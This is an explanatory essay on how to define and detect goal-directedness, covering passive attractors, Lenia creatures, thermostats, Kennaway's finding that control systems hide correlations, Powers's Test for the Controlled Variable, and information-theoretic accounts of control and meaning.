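Nagel's solution was to require that the forces deflecting a system be independent of those restoring it. This led to the dispute about the Watt governor and the shattered bowl, but Bedau also considers whether other variables might have to be independent instead. Requiring any two independent variables would count a pendulum as goal-directed if it hung from a rubber band whose length changes with the temperature, or from a balloon that drifts up and down through slightly different gravity. Requiring two independent restoring forces, like the kidneys and the muscles, would still include a pendulum with a steel bob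 and a magnet underneath. Requiring the two forces to be coordinated would exclude the magnetic pendulum, but it would also exclude the kidneys and muscles, which respond separately to the water in the blood.

Bedau finally considers the suggestion that the link between deflection and restoration must be complex and indirect. He replies with a pendulum hung from another pendulum in a gravity-free chamber, with an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall and a rubber band whose length depends on the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge. The added complexity makes the system no more goal-directed than before. This is a good argument against complexity as the missing ingredient, but a weaker one against structural conditions in general, because the failure of six conditions does not show that every such condition would fail.

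Heylighen's energy condition deals with the ball more simply, because the ball comes to rest by losing energy and needs none to stay there. But the condition admits some unlikely systems. Consider the furnace controlled only by an outdoor thermometer. Let T be the room temperature, T₀ the outdoor temperature, k the heat the house loses per hour for each degree of difference, and C the heat needed to warm the house by one degree. The furnace supplies k(20 − T₀), so

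C · dT/dt = k(20 − T₀) − k(T − T₀) = k(20 − T)

When a furnace's output offsets the effect of the weather, the room approaches 20 degrees from any starting temperature, although nothing measures the room. Heat constantly flows through the house, so 20 degrees is an attractor far from equilibrium. *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, from the Brussels research group CLEA, lists thermostats among goal-directed systems, and by Heylighen's definition this furnace seems to be goal-directed too.

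Controllers and passive systems produce different statistics when disturbances persist, even if both recover from a brief push. If it is 0 degrees outside and an open window raises the heat loss per degree by a quarter, the house without a thermostat settles at 16 degrees, much as a ball in a steady wind comes to rest away from the centre of its bowl. A thermostat with a large enough furnace keeps the room near 20.

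The vortex in a draining bathtub also depends on a constant flow, and it usually re-forms after someone stirs the water. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) requires its far-from-equilibrium systems not only to take in energy but also to acquire reliable information about their surroundings and use it to control their own survival. This seems to exclude the vortex, but it would also exclude the thermostat, which does nothing to keep itself in existence.

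### Creatures in Lenia

A 2026 study challenges the energy condition with a system that has no energy but behaves more like an animal than a vortex does. The system, Lenia, is a simulated grid of cells, each with a value between 0 and 1. At every step, each cell's value rises or falls according to a fixed function of a weighted average of the cells around it. Some patterns keep their shape as they travel across the grid, and researchers call them creatures.

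Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, hid parts of the grid from four of these creatures, so cells near a hidden region averaged only what remained visible. They built ten environments with hidden regions of various shapes, started each creature at the centre facing each of 360 directions, and ran the simulation for 2,000 steps. Three of the four tended to turn away from the hidden regions or travel along their edges, while the fourth died on meeting them. Nobody had designed the creatures to avoid anything, and their survival varied a good deal between species.

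To find out why the creatures turned, Cool and colleagues permanently hid a three-by-three block of cells, testing each position on a creature's body separately. They counted a creature as recovered once its cell values, sorted from highest to lowest, were again about as close to the typical list as those of undisturbed creatures. This measure ignores how the cells are arranged, so two different shapes can score alike, but Cool and colleagues report that it reliably separates survival from death and from changes into other patterns. A block on either flank generally turned the creature toward the opposite side. Large turns occurred only after long recoveries in which the shape was badly distorted, and the block positions that caused them were next to positions where a block killed the creature or changed it into another pattern.

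Cool and colleagues explain this by what they call partial equifinality. The creature's shape returns to its attractor, but its heading doesn't return to what it was, because the attractor includes creatures facing any direction. A disturbance that nearly pushes the creature out of the basin can therefore leave it intact but travelling in a new direction. The new direction tends to lead out of danger, but they note that this is a property of the particular creature and could have been otherwise. They suggest that the creature's goal may be to persist as a recognisable pattern, which would make avoiding hidden regions a by-product. Someone who recorded only the creatures' paths would probably have taken the avoidance to be the goal.

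By Heylighen's definition none of this is goal-directed, because Lenia has no energy variable. According to Cool and colleagues, he justifies the restriction by saying that the ball does not show "what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness". They object that the restriction could exclude any system whose use of energy is unusual or hidden, however rich its behaviour. The computer running Lenia consumes power, but it would also consume power while simulating a marble in a bowl. Together, the vortex and the creatures suggest that energy is the wrong criterion. Cool and colleagues would prefer to place all such systems, including the ball, on one scale according to the geometry of their attractors and basins. They leave open whether geometry is enough to measure goal-directedness.

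### Value

Bedau thinks the ball lacks value, in the sense that nothing need benefit when it returns to the bottom. He imagines an animal whose sense of balance depends on a marble-like body in a bowl-like organ, and people who place a marble in a bowl to test how stable a surface is. The marble moves just as the ball does, but its movement now serves a goal. Being part of something larger doesn't explain the difference, because a solar system could also contain a simple equilibrium system without either having a goal. There must be a beneficiary with interests of its own, such as a person or a plant. A vortex doesn't qualify, because the water flowing into it keeps it going but does it no good.

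If Bedau is right, no record of the marble's movements could establish whether they serve a goal, because the same movements occur with and without a beneficiary. An observer would have to find out who benefits from them. Bedau's proposal also has trouble with a thermostat that keeps heating a house after the last tenant has left, since it works as it did before but no longer benefits anyone. Bedau could say that heating a house usually benefits people, but then whether this thermostat is goal-directed would depend on what happens in other houses.

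### Counting attractors as weak optimizers

Others accept that a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley counts as an optimizer or as goal-directed. *Defining optimization* treats attractors as optimizers and responds to the objection with "We tend to bite this bullet", though it regards agents as the more interesting class. Babcock and McShea similarly hold that a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed but not an agent, because gravity directs it from outside. Flint describes a continuum from a ball alone in a valley to a ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. If someone builds a barrier across the slope, the ball gets past it only when the robot is there to move it.

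Bedau reports Nagel's objection that a concept of goal-directedness would be superfluous if it applied to nearly all processes. The objection is not decisive if goal-directedness comes in degrees, since temperature is worth measuring even though everything around us has one. But it is difficult to find a scale that puts systems in a sensible order. Ranking them by the size of the basin, meaning the range of starting points that lead to the same end state, would place rivers too high, because rain that falls anywhere in a great river's catchment can end up at the same mouth. Ranking them by their ability to get past a barrier has a similar problem, because water rises behind a dam until it spills over.

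Retargetability is a better test, since a small turn of the dial gives a thermostat a new target and a river has no such control. However, Bedau's pendulum also passes if the magnet beneath it is an electromagnet placed to one side, because flipping a tiny switch changes where the bob comes to rest. A review posted under Flint's essay argues that his definition omits learning, which lets an agent steer towards its end in a whole class of worlds without being told which one it is in. Without that requirement, the review argues, bacteria and runaway global warming would belong in the same category as dangerous AI.

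Bedau also objects that if every equilibrium counts as a goal, a defective system would be directed to the wrong goal, because it is plastic and persistent with respect to the wrong state. For example, a thermostat set to 20 degrees whose sensor reads eight degrees too high will hold the house at 12. One can say that 12 degrees is now its goal, but then it is hard to say in what sense the thermostat is broken.

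### The bottle cap

In *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, Daniel Filan uses the bottle cap, an example Abram Demski suggested to him in conversation, to object to a different kind of definition. Under this definition, a system optimizes for something if there is more of that thing than there would be if the system did not exist or had been scrambled. A bottle cap would then count as an optimizer of water in the bottle, because without it the water could spill or evaporate. Filan adds that the definition also excludes some genuine optimizers. An example would be a thermostat with a spare wired to take over the moment it fails, because removing the first thermostat makes no difference to the room.

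Flint gives two reasons why the capped bottle is not an optimizing system. The target set (all the water inside) is no smaller than the basin, and a molecule placed outside does not tend to go back in. Both are correct if the target is water inside the bottle, but the target could also be water settled at the bottom. If someone shakes a capped bottle, turns it upside down and stands it up again, the water returns to the bottom, whereas an open bottle would empty. The cap therefore enlarges the basin of an attractor, as the robot does for the ball in the valley. Flint could reply that this makes the bottle a weak optimizing system, and that it is a mistake to ask whether the cap is the part that does the optimizing. He gives that answer when Filan asks whether a person's liver, without which the person could not earn money, is working to increase their bank balance.

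The energy condition excludes the bottle, which needs no supply of energy to stay closed. Nagel's original requirement also excludes it, because the force of the cap on the water depends by physical law on the force of the water on the cap. Bedau's appeal to value seems to include the bottle, at least as part of a larger system containing someone who will want a drink.

### A record that never leaves the target

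All these definitions depend on what a system would do from states it may never visit. A ball at rest at the bottom of a bowl, a ball at rest on a level table and a ball glued in place all produce the same record, but only the ball in the bowl would roll back if moved. An observer who sees a room stay between 19.5 and 20.5 degrees for a year cannot tell from that record what would happen if the room started at 10 degrees.

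An observer can estimate how quickly a system returns from small displacements by recording its fluctuations around the target. Suppose the deviation d from the target follows d(t+1) = a · d(t) + noise, with a between 0 and 1 and the noise independent from one step to the next. Over a long record, the correlation between successive deviations approaches a, which determines the rate of return. This estimate doesn't show how far the system can be displaced and still return, because small fluctuations cover only the part of the basin near the target. The more tightly a system keeps to its target, the smaller that part is.

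Accidental disturbances can sometimes take the place of deliberate experiments. If a power cut in January lets the house cool to 8 degrees, the log will show it warming up again, and several power cuts of different lengths would reveal more of the basin of attraction. But the house with no indoor thermometer would also return to 20 degrees, only more slowly than one with a thermostat and heat to spare. Records can also omit failures. Someone who saw only the Lenia creatures that survived would see every disturbance end in recovery.

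An experimenter who chooses the perturbations and keeps every run avoids that last problem, but one kind of perturbation explores only part of the basin. Cool and colleagues could restart the same creature as often as they liked and hide any cells they chose, but they still consider it intractable to list the whole basin.

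## Control systems and the correlations they remove

A good thermostat keeps the indoor temperature almost constant, and a quantity that barely varies can hardly be correlated with anything. Someone who searches a record for correlations between a system's actions and its results may therefore find none, even though the system is succeeding.

### Friedman's thermostat

Economists call this problem Friedman's thermostat. *The success of monetarism and the death of the correlation*, a post on the blog Utopia, You Are Standing in It, quotes the economist Nick Rowe's version. In a house with a good thermostat, the furnace burns less oil when it is warmer outside, so oil use and outdoor temperature have a strong negative correlation. But neither is correlated with the indoor temperature. One econometrician concludes that the only effect of burning oil is to make it colder outside. A second concludes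 that warm weather reduces oil use and has no effect on the indoor temperature. Both think burning oil doesn't affect the indoor temperature, so they switch off the furnace to save money.

The second econometrician is nearly right. While the thermostat is working, warmer weather reduces oil burning and leaves the indoor temperature unchanged. But the econometrician wrongly infers from this how the house would behave without its thermostat, when the record contains no data from that condition.

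The name comes from *The Fed's Thermostat* (2003), a newspaper article by the economist Milton Friedman. Friedman compared US inflation before the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room without a thermostat, and inflation afterwards to that of the same room with a reasonably good one. He used the equation MV = Py, in which M is the quantity of money, V its velocity (how often it changes hands), P the price level and y output. To keep prices steady, the Federal Reserve had to adjust M to offset changes in V and y. It let money grow by 3.2% a year from 1988 to 1997, while velocity rose, and by 7.5% a year afterwards, while velocity fell.

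This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the house. Friedman calls the equation a truism, and economists calculate velocity as Py/M. If Py grows steadily for some unrelated reason, any change in M produces an opposite change in V by arithmetic alone. The outdoor thermometer's reading, by contrast, does not depend on how much oil the furnace burns.

Imperfect control can also leave a correlation of either sign. "Utopia, You Are Standing in It" reports the economist Levis Kochin's finding that a central bank unsure how strongly money affects prices should act cautiously, and that this caution leaves money and inflation negatively correlated. Random errors in controlling the money supply make the correlation positive.

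### Faithfulness

Many methods for inferring a causal graph from observational data assume faithfulness. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, defines this as the assumption that no correlation among the variables, conditional or otherwise, is zero unless the Markov condition requires it to be, and summarizes it as "no causation without correlation". Under the Markov condition, the joint distribution is a product of factors, one for each variable given its direct causes, as in the example of the mouse in the corridor.

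People usually defend the assumption by arguing that exceptions would require a coincidence. For example, cold weather can affect the indoor temperature by two routes, cooling the house through its walls and warming it by way of the furnace. If someone picked the strengths of these effects at random, the probability that they would cancel exactly would be zero. Kennaway objects that a thermostat produces an exact match whatever the strengths are, because it controls the furnace to cancel the effect of the weather.

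### An integrating controller

Kennaway's simplest example has four variables. P is the perception, the quantity that the controller measures and keeps near a set value. R is the reference, or set value. O is the controller's output, and D is the disturbance, which covers every other influence on P. They obey two equations:

dO/dt = k(R − P)

P = O + D

The output rises while P is below R, falls while P is above R, and stays constant when they are equal. Engineers call this an integrating controller because its output adds up the error R − P over time. The gain k sets how fast the output changes. Kennaway used R = 0 and k = 100, so the controller corrects most of a sudden disturbance within about a hundredth of a second. He then let D vary smoothly and at random, with a standard deviation of 1 and no correlation between values a second or more apart, and simulated 1,000 seconds in steps of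 0.001 seconds.

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| O and P | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| P and D | Yes, from D to P | 0.043 |
| O and D | No, only by way of P | −0.999 |

The standard deviation of D was 23.2 times that of P. Variables with a direct causal link have correlations close to zero, while those without one are almost perfectly correlated.

The zero between O and P follows from the first equation. With R = 0, P equals −(1/k) · dO/dt, so P is proportional to the rate of change of O. Over a run of length T, the average product of O and its rate of change is

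(1/T) ∫ O · (dO/dt) dt = [O(T)² − O(0)²] / 2T

If O stays within bounds, the right-hand side shrinks to zero as T grows, and so does the average rate of change. The covariance of O and P is therefore zero in the long run. Informally, the output passes through any given value as often while rising as while falling, so its value doesn't help predict whether it is rising. This holds for any gain and any disturbance that keeps the output within bounds, so adjusting the parameters doesn't restore the correlation.

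The strong correlation between O and D comes from the high gain. Substituting the second equation into the first gives dO/dt = −k(O + D), so O moves towards −D, and it moves faster when k is larger. If D changes little in a time 1/k, O stays close to −D.

The remaining figures follow from D = P − O. Because O and P are uncorrelated, their variances add up to the variance of D, and

corr(P, D) = σ(P)/σ(D) and corr(O, D) = −σ(O)/σ(D)

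where σ is the standard deviation. A 23.2-fold reduction gives 0.043 and −0.999, the values in the table. The squares of the two correlations always add up to 1, so improving this controller moves correlation with the disturbance from P to O.

The formula shows that the correlation of 0.043 is real, and a long enough run would reveal it. Kennaway treats it as indistinguishable from zero because unrelated signals of this kind and length often show a correlation as large. Only the zero correlation between O and P violates faithfulness exactly, but the difference may not matter much to an observer with limited data. Finite-sample guarantees for methods of finding causal graphs often require the relevant associations to stay some distance from zero, as Ni (2026) notes in the review *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, and a good controller pushes them towards zero.

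### The pattern as a signature

The remaining correlation, between O and D, is the match between response and circumstances that Sommerhoff called directive correlation. An observer can't identify a goal from this correlation alone, because a ball in a bowl shows it too.

Suppose a slowly varying force D pushes the ball sideways. Let P be the ball's position, measured from the bottom of the bowl, and O the force with which the slope pushes it back. For small displacements, O = −sP, where s depends on how steep the bowl is. With enough friction, the ball is always close to the point where the forces balance, so O = −D and P = D/s. O cancels D, as it does in the controller, but P also varies with D.

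| Pair | Integrating controller | Ball in a bowl |
|---|---|---|
| Response and disturbance | −0.999 | −1 |
| Disturbance and the quantity it acts on | 0.043 | 1 |
| Response and that quantity | 0.002 | −1 |

No single correlation distinguishes the two systems, but a combination is characteristic of the controller. The disturbance and the response correlate strongly with each other but hardly at all with the variable that connects them.

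Some controllers don't show this pattern. If the output is proportional to the error, O = k(R − P), and the reference is fixed, O and P have a correlation of −1, as they do for the ball. Kennaway simulated a controller of this kind and found a correlation of only −0.041. He describes the reference as constant, but he also reports a correlation of 0.997 between P and R, so the reference must have been varying.

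In that example the environment accumulates the output, much as a house accumulates heat. One disturbance, D_O, adds to the output before it accumulates, and another, D_P, adds directly to P. The output's correlation with D_O was −0.527, but its correlation with D_P was only −0.031, although the controller was counteracting both. To hold P still against D_P, the output must cancel D_P's rate of change, and a bounded quantity is uncorrelated with its own rate of change. A controller's output can therefore also be nearly uncorrelated with a disturbance it is counteracting.

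The correlations change again when the goal moves. When Kennaway let R vary independently of D in the first system, the output had a correlation of 0.718 with P, 0.717 with R and −0.718 with D, but −0.002 with the error, the only variable it directly depends on. The strongest sign of control was then the correlation of 0.998 between P and R. An observer could use this correlation to detect control in a thermostat, whose dial is visible, but an animal's reference is internal and may be hard to find.

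Passive systems can also produce this pattern. Kennaway compares an object nailed to a wall to a ball in a very steep bowl. If the object moves too little to measure, an observer will record a constant position and a reaction force that matches every push. Kennaway doesn't count the nail as a control system because it doesn't draw on a source of energy, which the correlations don't reveal.

A more troublesome case is the bathtub with a steady inflow and an open drain that Blom and Mooij (2021) analyse in *Causality and independence in perfectly adapted dynamical systems*. If someone widens the drain, the outflow rises and the water level falls until the outflow equals the inflow again. Once the tub has settled, the outflow is independent of the drain's size, but the water level depends on it strongly. Blom and Mooij call this perfect adaptation, in which a variable first responds to a lasting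 change but eventually returns to its original value.

The water level in a leaky bathtub changes at a rate proportional to the inflow minus the outflow. This is the equation of Kennaway's controller, with the level as the output, the outflow as the perception and the inflow as the reference. Kennaway denies that a leaky bathtub is a control system, and says that very small or zero steady-state error is almost the defining characteristic of control systems. But the tub's outflow has no steady-state error either. Someone could reply that the tub controls its outflow in a minimal sense, much as others accept that a ball rolling downhill is minimally goal-directed. Anyone who finds that absurd has to distinguish the tub from a control system by something other than the correlations.

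### Disturbances that nobody measures

So far the observer has had a complete record of D, which is unrealistic because D includes every influence on P apart from the controller's output. In another simulation, Kennaway split D into a measured part, D₀, with 90% of the variance, and an independent unmeasured part, D₁. The output's correlation with D₀ was −0.947, close to the −√0.9 expected if the output cancels all of D. By the same reasoning, the correlation would be about −0.71 if the observer measured half the variance, and −0.32 if they measured a tenth.

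An unmeasured disturbance weakens the correlation between the output and its effect far more. When the whole disturbance is recorded, O + D equals P exactly. When only D₀ was recorded, the sum O + D₀ had a correlation of only 0.132 with P, because the standard deviation of P was 0.046 and that of the unmeasured disturbance was 0.318. Better control reduces the variation in P, so a smaller unmeasured disturbance is enough to hide the output's effect.

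Unmeasured disturbances can also reveal feedback. A device that sensed and cancelled only D₀, like the furnace wired to an outdoor thermometer, would not protect P from D₁, and P would vary about seven times as much as in Kennaway's simulation. Kennaway concludes that no control is possible without sensing the controlled variable itself. This is too strong for a closed house, where the outdoor temperature accounts for nearly all the heat loss, but it is right about systems that face many kinds of disturbance. *A Psychological Perspective on Purpose*, a chapter on control theory and behaviour, gives the example of a car's cruise control, which senses only speed but compensates for hills, headwinds, a heavy trailer, a leaking tyre and a fouled spark plug.

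Disturbances can also be too fast for the controller to counteract. Kennaway repeated his simulations with a gain of 1 and disturbances that varied over a tenth of a second, ten times faster than the controller could respond. In the simplest system, most of the variance of D then passes to P, as it would without a controller, yet the output is still uncorrelated with P.

### The Test for the Controlled Variable

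If a successful controller removes the effects of disturbances, an experimenter can look for effects that ought to occur and don't. William T. Powers, an engineer who applied control theory to human and animal behaviour, called this procedure the Test for the Controlled Variable. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Guess which variable the system controls.
2. Choose a disturbance with a visible physical route to that variable, and work out how far it would move the variable if nothing opposed it.
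3. Apply the disturbance, weakly and slowly enough for a control system to keep up.
4. Compare the actual movement with the prediction. If the variable moves as far as predicted, the guess is probably wrong. If it moves much less, something may be opposing the disturbance.
5. Look for something that changed in a way that cancels the disturbance. This may be the system's output.
6. Repeat with related variables, since the system may be sensing something close to what the experimenter measures and not exactly that.

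In Kennaway's first simulation, the disturbance alone would have given P a standard deviation of 1, but the actual figure was 0.043. A shortfall that large would be strong evidence that something was opposing the disturbance. The second step is essential because the lack of an effect is evidence of control only if there was good reason to expect an effect. For example, ice on a pond doesn't change the temperature of a house, but that isn't evidence that a controller is preventing it.

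Of the earlier examples, the toy that replays a mouse's path fails the test because it doesn't correct its course when pushed. The furnace wired to the outdoor thermometer passes when the night is cold but fails when a window is open, so testing with a single disturbance is not enough.

*A Psychological Perspective on Purpose* applies the Test to Mr Smith, who is walking down the street. He might be out for exercise, calming down after an argument, breaking in new shoes or going to buy a newspaper. He is also wearing out his soles, which is presumably a side effect. Watching him doesn't show which of these he is trying to do. If he accepts a lift from an experimenter, he probably isn't out for exercise. If he turns round when he hears that the corner shop has sold out of newspapers but a machine in the other direction still has some, he probably wants a newspaper.

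These experiments are better at ruling out goals than at confirming them. The man might also refuse the lift because he is breaking in his shoes or distrusts strangers. If he walks on after hearing about the newspapers, he may not have believed what he was told. The experimenter assumes that the man wants only one of the things on the list and that he understands the situation as the experimenter does.

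The Test also fails if the disturbance is too strong. An experimenter who forces the controlled variable to a fixed value has to overpower the controller, which may then behave in ways that reveal little about how it normally works. A weaker push does not fix the variable and only adds another disturbance. Kennaway concludes that the standard idea of an intervention is hard to apply to a controlled variable.

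A clear result can still mislead an investigator about what a system senses. In Kennaway's example, a candle placed beside a room thermostat reduces the furnace's output, and an ice cube would increase it. An investigator might then look for a device in the furnace that detects candles, although the thermostat senses only temperature.

The bathtub also passes the Test. Widening the drain ought to increase the outflow permanently, but the outflow returns to its old value because the water level falls just enough to offset the wider drain. An investigator could exclude the tub by requiring a sensor and a stored reference value, but finding those requires examining the system's internal workings.

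### Mutual information and faster sampling

Kennaway considers the obvious objection that he should have used mutual information instead of the correlation coefficient. His example is a voltage source connected to a capacitor. The current is proportional to the rate of change of the voltage, so the two are uncorrelated. If the voltage is a sine wave, a plot of current against voltage is an ellipse, and mutual information would detect the relation.

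However, this doesn't work if the voltage varies at random and the observer takes readings too far apart. In Kennaway's simulation, the voltage had no correlation with its value one unit of time later. Readings taken further apart than that gave a shapeless cloud of points. As the interval grows, the mutual information between any reading and all the others tends to zero, and collecting more readings at the same interval does not help.

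The same applies to O and P in the controller. Because the disturbance is Gaussian and the equations are linear, zero correlation between O and P at the same instant means that they are independent, so their mutual information at that instant is zero too. The dependence appears only across time:

O(t + δ) − O(t) ≈ −kδ · P(t)

D varies on a timescale of one second, so an observer who takes readings much more often than once a second can recover this rule and estimate k. With slower readings, the observer can still see that O is close to −D and that P = O + D, because both hold at every instant, but can no longer see how the controller responds to P.

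Fast sampling therefore answers a large part of the objection, provided the observer can measure P precisely. A measurement error of 0.05 would hide the variations in P, which have a standard deviation of 0.043, while the output, with a standard deviation of about 1, would still be easy to read. Sampling alone also doesn't show which variable drives the other. Some laboratory power supplies fix the current instead of the voltage, so that the current drives the voltage, but the same equation relates them in both cases.

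### Causal graphs with cycles

Kennaway also argued that no method that needs faithfulness could work on control systems, even if it allowed for feedback. Methods for graphs with cycles have since become much better. FCI is an established algorithm that infers causal relations from conditional independences and allows for hidden common causes. *Constraint-Based Causal Discovery using Partial Ancestral Graphs in the presence of Cycles* (2020) proves that FCI remains correct when the causes form loops. But the proof assumes a version of faithfulness adapted to cycles, so Kennaway's objection still applies.

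Ni describes several other methods that rely on the shape of the noise or on instruments. An instrument is an outside variable known to affect only one part of the system directly. In a heated house, the weather could serve as an instrument for the room and the dial as one for the furnace. In the simplest case, the controller follows O = k(R − P) and the environment follows P = O + D. Raising D by one unit changes P by 1/(1 + k) and O by −k/(1 + k). Dividing the change in O by the change in P gives −k, the controller's response to P, without any assumption of faithfulness.

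With k = 100, the calculation divides −0.990 by 0.0099, so a tiny error in measuring the change in P causes a large error in the estimate. For an integrating controller that has settled, the change in P is zero and the division is impossible. Ni also shows that systems with different dynamics can have the same equilibrium distribution, so no amount of equilibrium data can distinguish them.

Blom and Mooij explain what happens when someone applies a standard algorithm anyway. They use the economist Herbert Simon's method for working out the order in which a set of equations determines its variables. In Kennaway's controller, dO/dt is zero once the system has settled, so the first equation reduces to P = R, which doesn't contain O. In Simon's ordering, the reference therefore determines P, and then P and D together determine O. A graph of the statistical dependences would have an arrow from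 P to O but none from O to P, although physically the output acts on P at every moment.

Blom and Mooij think something similar may happen in biology. A data set on signalling proteins in cells is a standard benchmark for causal discovery, but some algorithms draw arrows in the opposite direction from the one biologists expect. They built a model of part of the protein network with perfect adaptation and showed that it could explain certain observations in the data. They don't claim the model is realistic, and they conclude that the causal structure of this pathway is far from understood.

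They also prove a result that resembles a formal version of Powers's test. An experimenter changes one known mechanism in a system, lets the system settle, and compares the distributions before and after. If the distribution of the variable that the mechanism directly drives is unchanged, then under the theorem's assumptions the system is capable of perfect adaptation. The experimenter needs only equilibrium data, but has to intervene and know which mechanism the intervention changed. One of their examples is the bathtub, so the result detects perfect adaptation whether or not the system has a goal.

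## Information that helps a system reach an end

The output of a furnace with a thermostat is correlated with the weather, ice on the pond and the number of passers-by wearing coats. Only the correlation with the weather helps keep the room at 20 degrees. Several theories are meant to separate the correlations that matter to a goal from the rest by comparing how the system would fare with and without them.

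### How much information control needs

The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd found a limit on what a controller can achieve with a given amount of information. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), they measured control by how far it lowers the entropy of a system's state, which means how much more predictable the state becomes. An open-loop controller acts without measuring the state, while a closed-loop controller measures first and then chooses an action. If X is the state before the action, X′ the state afterwards and C the controller's reading, then

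H(X) − H(X′) ≤ L + I(X; C)

Here L is the most entropy that any available open-loop action could remove from any starting distribution. Feedback can therefore exceed L by at most the mutual information between the controller and the system.

The bound holds because a controller that has its reading carries out one action, as an open-loop controller would, and so removes at most L bits from the remaining uncertainty, H(X | C). Someone who knows the reading is then left with at least H(X | C) − L bits of uncertainty on average, and not knowing the reading can't lower that amount. H(X′) is therefore at least H(X | C) − L, and subtracting this from H(X) gives the bound.

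Suppose the system is a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the controller can flip it or leave it alone. Neither action makes the bit more predictable, so L is zero. Now let the controller read the bit with a 10% chance of error and flip it whenever the reading is 1. The reading carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the system, where 0.469 bits is the entropy of an event with a 10% chance. Afterwards the bit is 1 only if the reading was wrong, so its entropy is 0.469 bits. The controller has reduced the entropy by 0.531 bits, the most the bound allows.

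| Rule | Information gained (bits) | Entropy removed (bits) | Chance that the bit ends at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the bit when the reading is 1 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.9 |
| Flip the bit when the reading is 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0.1 |
| Read the bit but never flip it | 0.531 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Set the bit to 0 without reading it | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Two controllers with opposite targets get the same entropy score, so the score doesn't identify the target. A controller can also gain information and waste it. Setting the bit to 0 without reading it doesn't violate the bound, because a controller with that extra action has an L of 1 bit. The position of a ball in a bowl likewise becomes predictable without any measurement.

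The bound also fits Kennaway's integrating controller, in which the perception P is the sum of the output O and the disturbance D. A fixed output would shift P without making it more predictable, so any reduction in entropy requires an output that carries information about D. The controller made the standard deviation of P 23.2 times smaller than that of D, which for Gaussian variables means log₂ 23.2, or about 4.5 bits, less entropy. The correlation of −0.999 between O and D also corresponds to about 4.5 bits of mutual information. Knowing how well the best fixed output would do therefore lets us calculate the least information that a better result requires. That information need not come from feedback, since a furnace wired to an outdoor thermometer also carries information about the weather.

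### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby made a bolder claim in the title of their 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. In their theorem, S is the state of everything outside the regulator, R is the regulator's response, and the two together determine an outcome Z. A regulator is optimal if it makes the entropy of Z as low as possible. They proved that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state, so R is a function of S. They call this function a model.

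Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in different ways, and those responses lead to different outcomes. If it always chose the response whose outcome is more common overall, the outcomes would become more concentrated and their entropy would fall, so the original regulator could not have been optimal. Any variation in an optimal regulator's response to a state therefore leaves the outcome unchanged, and a simpler regulator could do without it.

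The theorem is much weaker than the title suggests. It doesn't show that a good regulator contains an internal picture of its surroundings or can predict anything. The function may give the same response to many states, or even to all of them. For the furnace wired to an outdoor thermometer, the "model" is just the fact that each outdoor temperature produces one level of heat.

Low entropy also does not imply success. In the example with three circumstances, the device whose response is always one step off fails every time. If the only possible outcomes are success and failure, the entropy of the device's outcome is zero, so by this criterion it regulates as well as a device that always succeeds.

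### Correlations that affect survival

Neither result identifies the outcome a system is directed toward. In *Meaning = Information + Evolution*, the physicist Rovelli (2016) proposed judging which correlations matter by their effect on survival. He starts from correlation as a purely physical fact. Each end of a compass needle can be a north or a south pole, but the two ends can't be the same, so only two of the four combinations are possible and each end carries one bit of information about the other. Such correlations exist everywhere in nature, and most mean nothing to anyone.

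Let x be a variable inside an organism, y a variable in its environment, and P the probability that the organism will be dead at some later time. Rovelli treats it as dead once its entropy has risen past a threshold. Now replace the joint distribution p(x, y) with the product p(x)p(y). This erases the correlation but leaves the distribution of each variable as it was. If P̃ is the new probability of death, the "significance" of the correlation is

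M = P̃ − P

Rovelli's example is a bacterium short of food, with the food either on its left or on its right. Suppose the two sides are equally likely, the bacterium swims toward the food 90% of the time, and swimming the other way is always fatal. Then P is 0.1, P̃ is 0.5 and M is 0.4. When food is abundant, swimming the wrong way does no harm and M is zero. Rovelli still counts the correlation as indirectly meaningful, because it could affect survival in another situation. He also counts any correlation that improves the chance of acquiring meaningful information later, and hopes this will extend the definition from bacteria to people reading newspapers. Counting these indirect cases makes the definition very hard to test, since almost any correlation might be useful in some situation.

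In *Does purely physical information have meaning?* (2020), Krzanowski argues that Rovelli's definition isn't purely physical, because Shannon's measure of information presupposes agents who exchange messages. This objection is weak, because Rovelli's count of possible states applies to a compass needle, which has no sender or receiver. Krzanowski's complaint that Rovelli stretches the word "meaning" is stronger. In his view, a cognitive agent creates meaning, and attributing it to every useful response of a plant or a single cell trivialises the concept. Rovelli claims only to supply the first link in a chain that leads to human meaning, so their disagreement is partly about how to use the word.

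Krzanowski also doubts that anyone can attribute purpose to an evolutionary process without hinting at a designer. But the formula for M doesn't involve evolution and depends only on what would happen next. A bacterium assembled by accident would have the same M as an identical one that evolved. Evolution explains why organisms have so many useful correlations, but it doesn't explain what makes a correlation useful.

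### Semantic information

Rovelli took his model from the physicists Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert, who published a fuller theory in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*. They define semantic information as the part of a system's information about its environment that is causally necessary for the system to keep existing. They avoid defining it by evolutionary history so that the theory can apply to rocks, robots and hurricanes as well as organisms.

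To calculate it, one first divides the world into a system and an environment, chooses a starting distribution for the two together, and chooses a period τ. One also needs a viability function, V, which measures how far the system still exists at the end of that period. Kolchinsky and Wolpert mainly use negative entropy:

V = −H(X_τ)

Here X_τ is the state of the system after time τ. Few arrangements of matter count as a living organism. Kolchinsky and Wolpert cite an estimate that, for the atoms of an *E. coli* bacterium, possible arrangements outnumber living ones by a factor of about 2^46,000,000. A system whose state is spread over a large range of possibilities is therefore probably not alive. But low entropy does not guarantee that a system is alive, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that a human and a rhinoceros both have low entropy, so a system could change from one into the other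 without losing viability.

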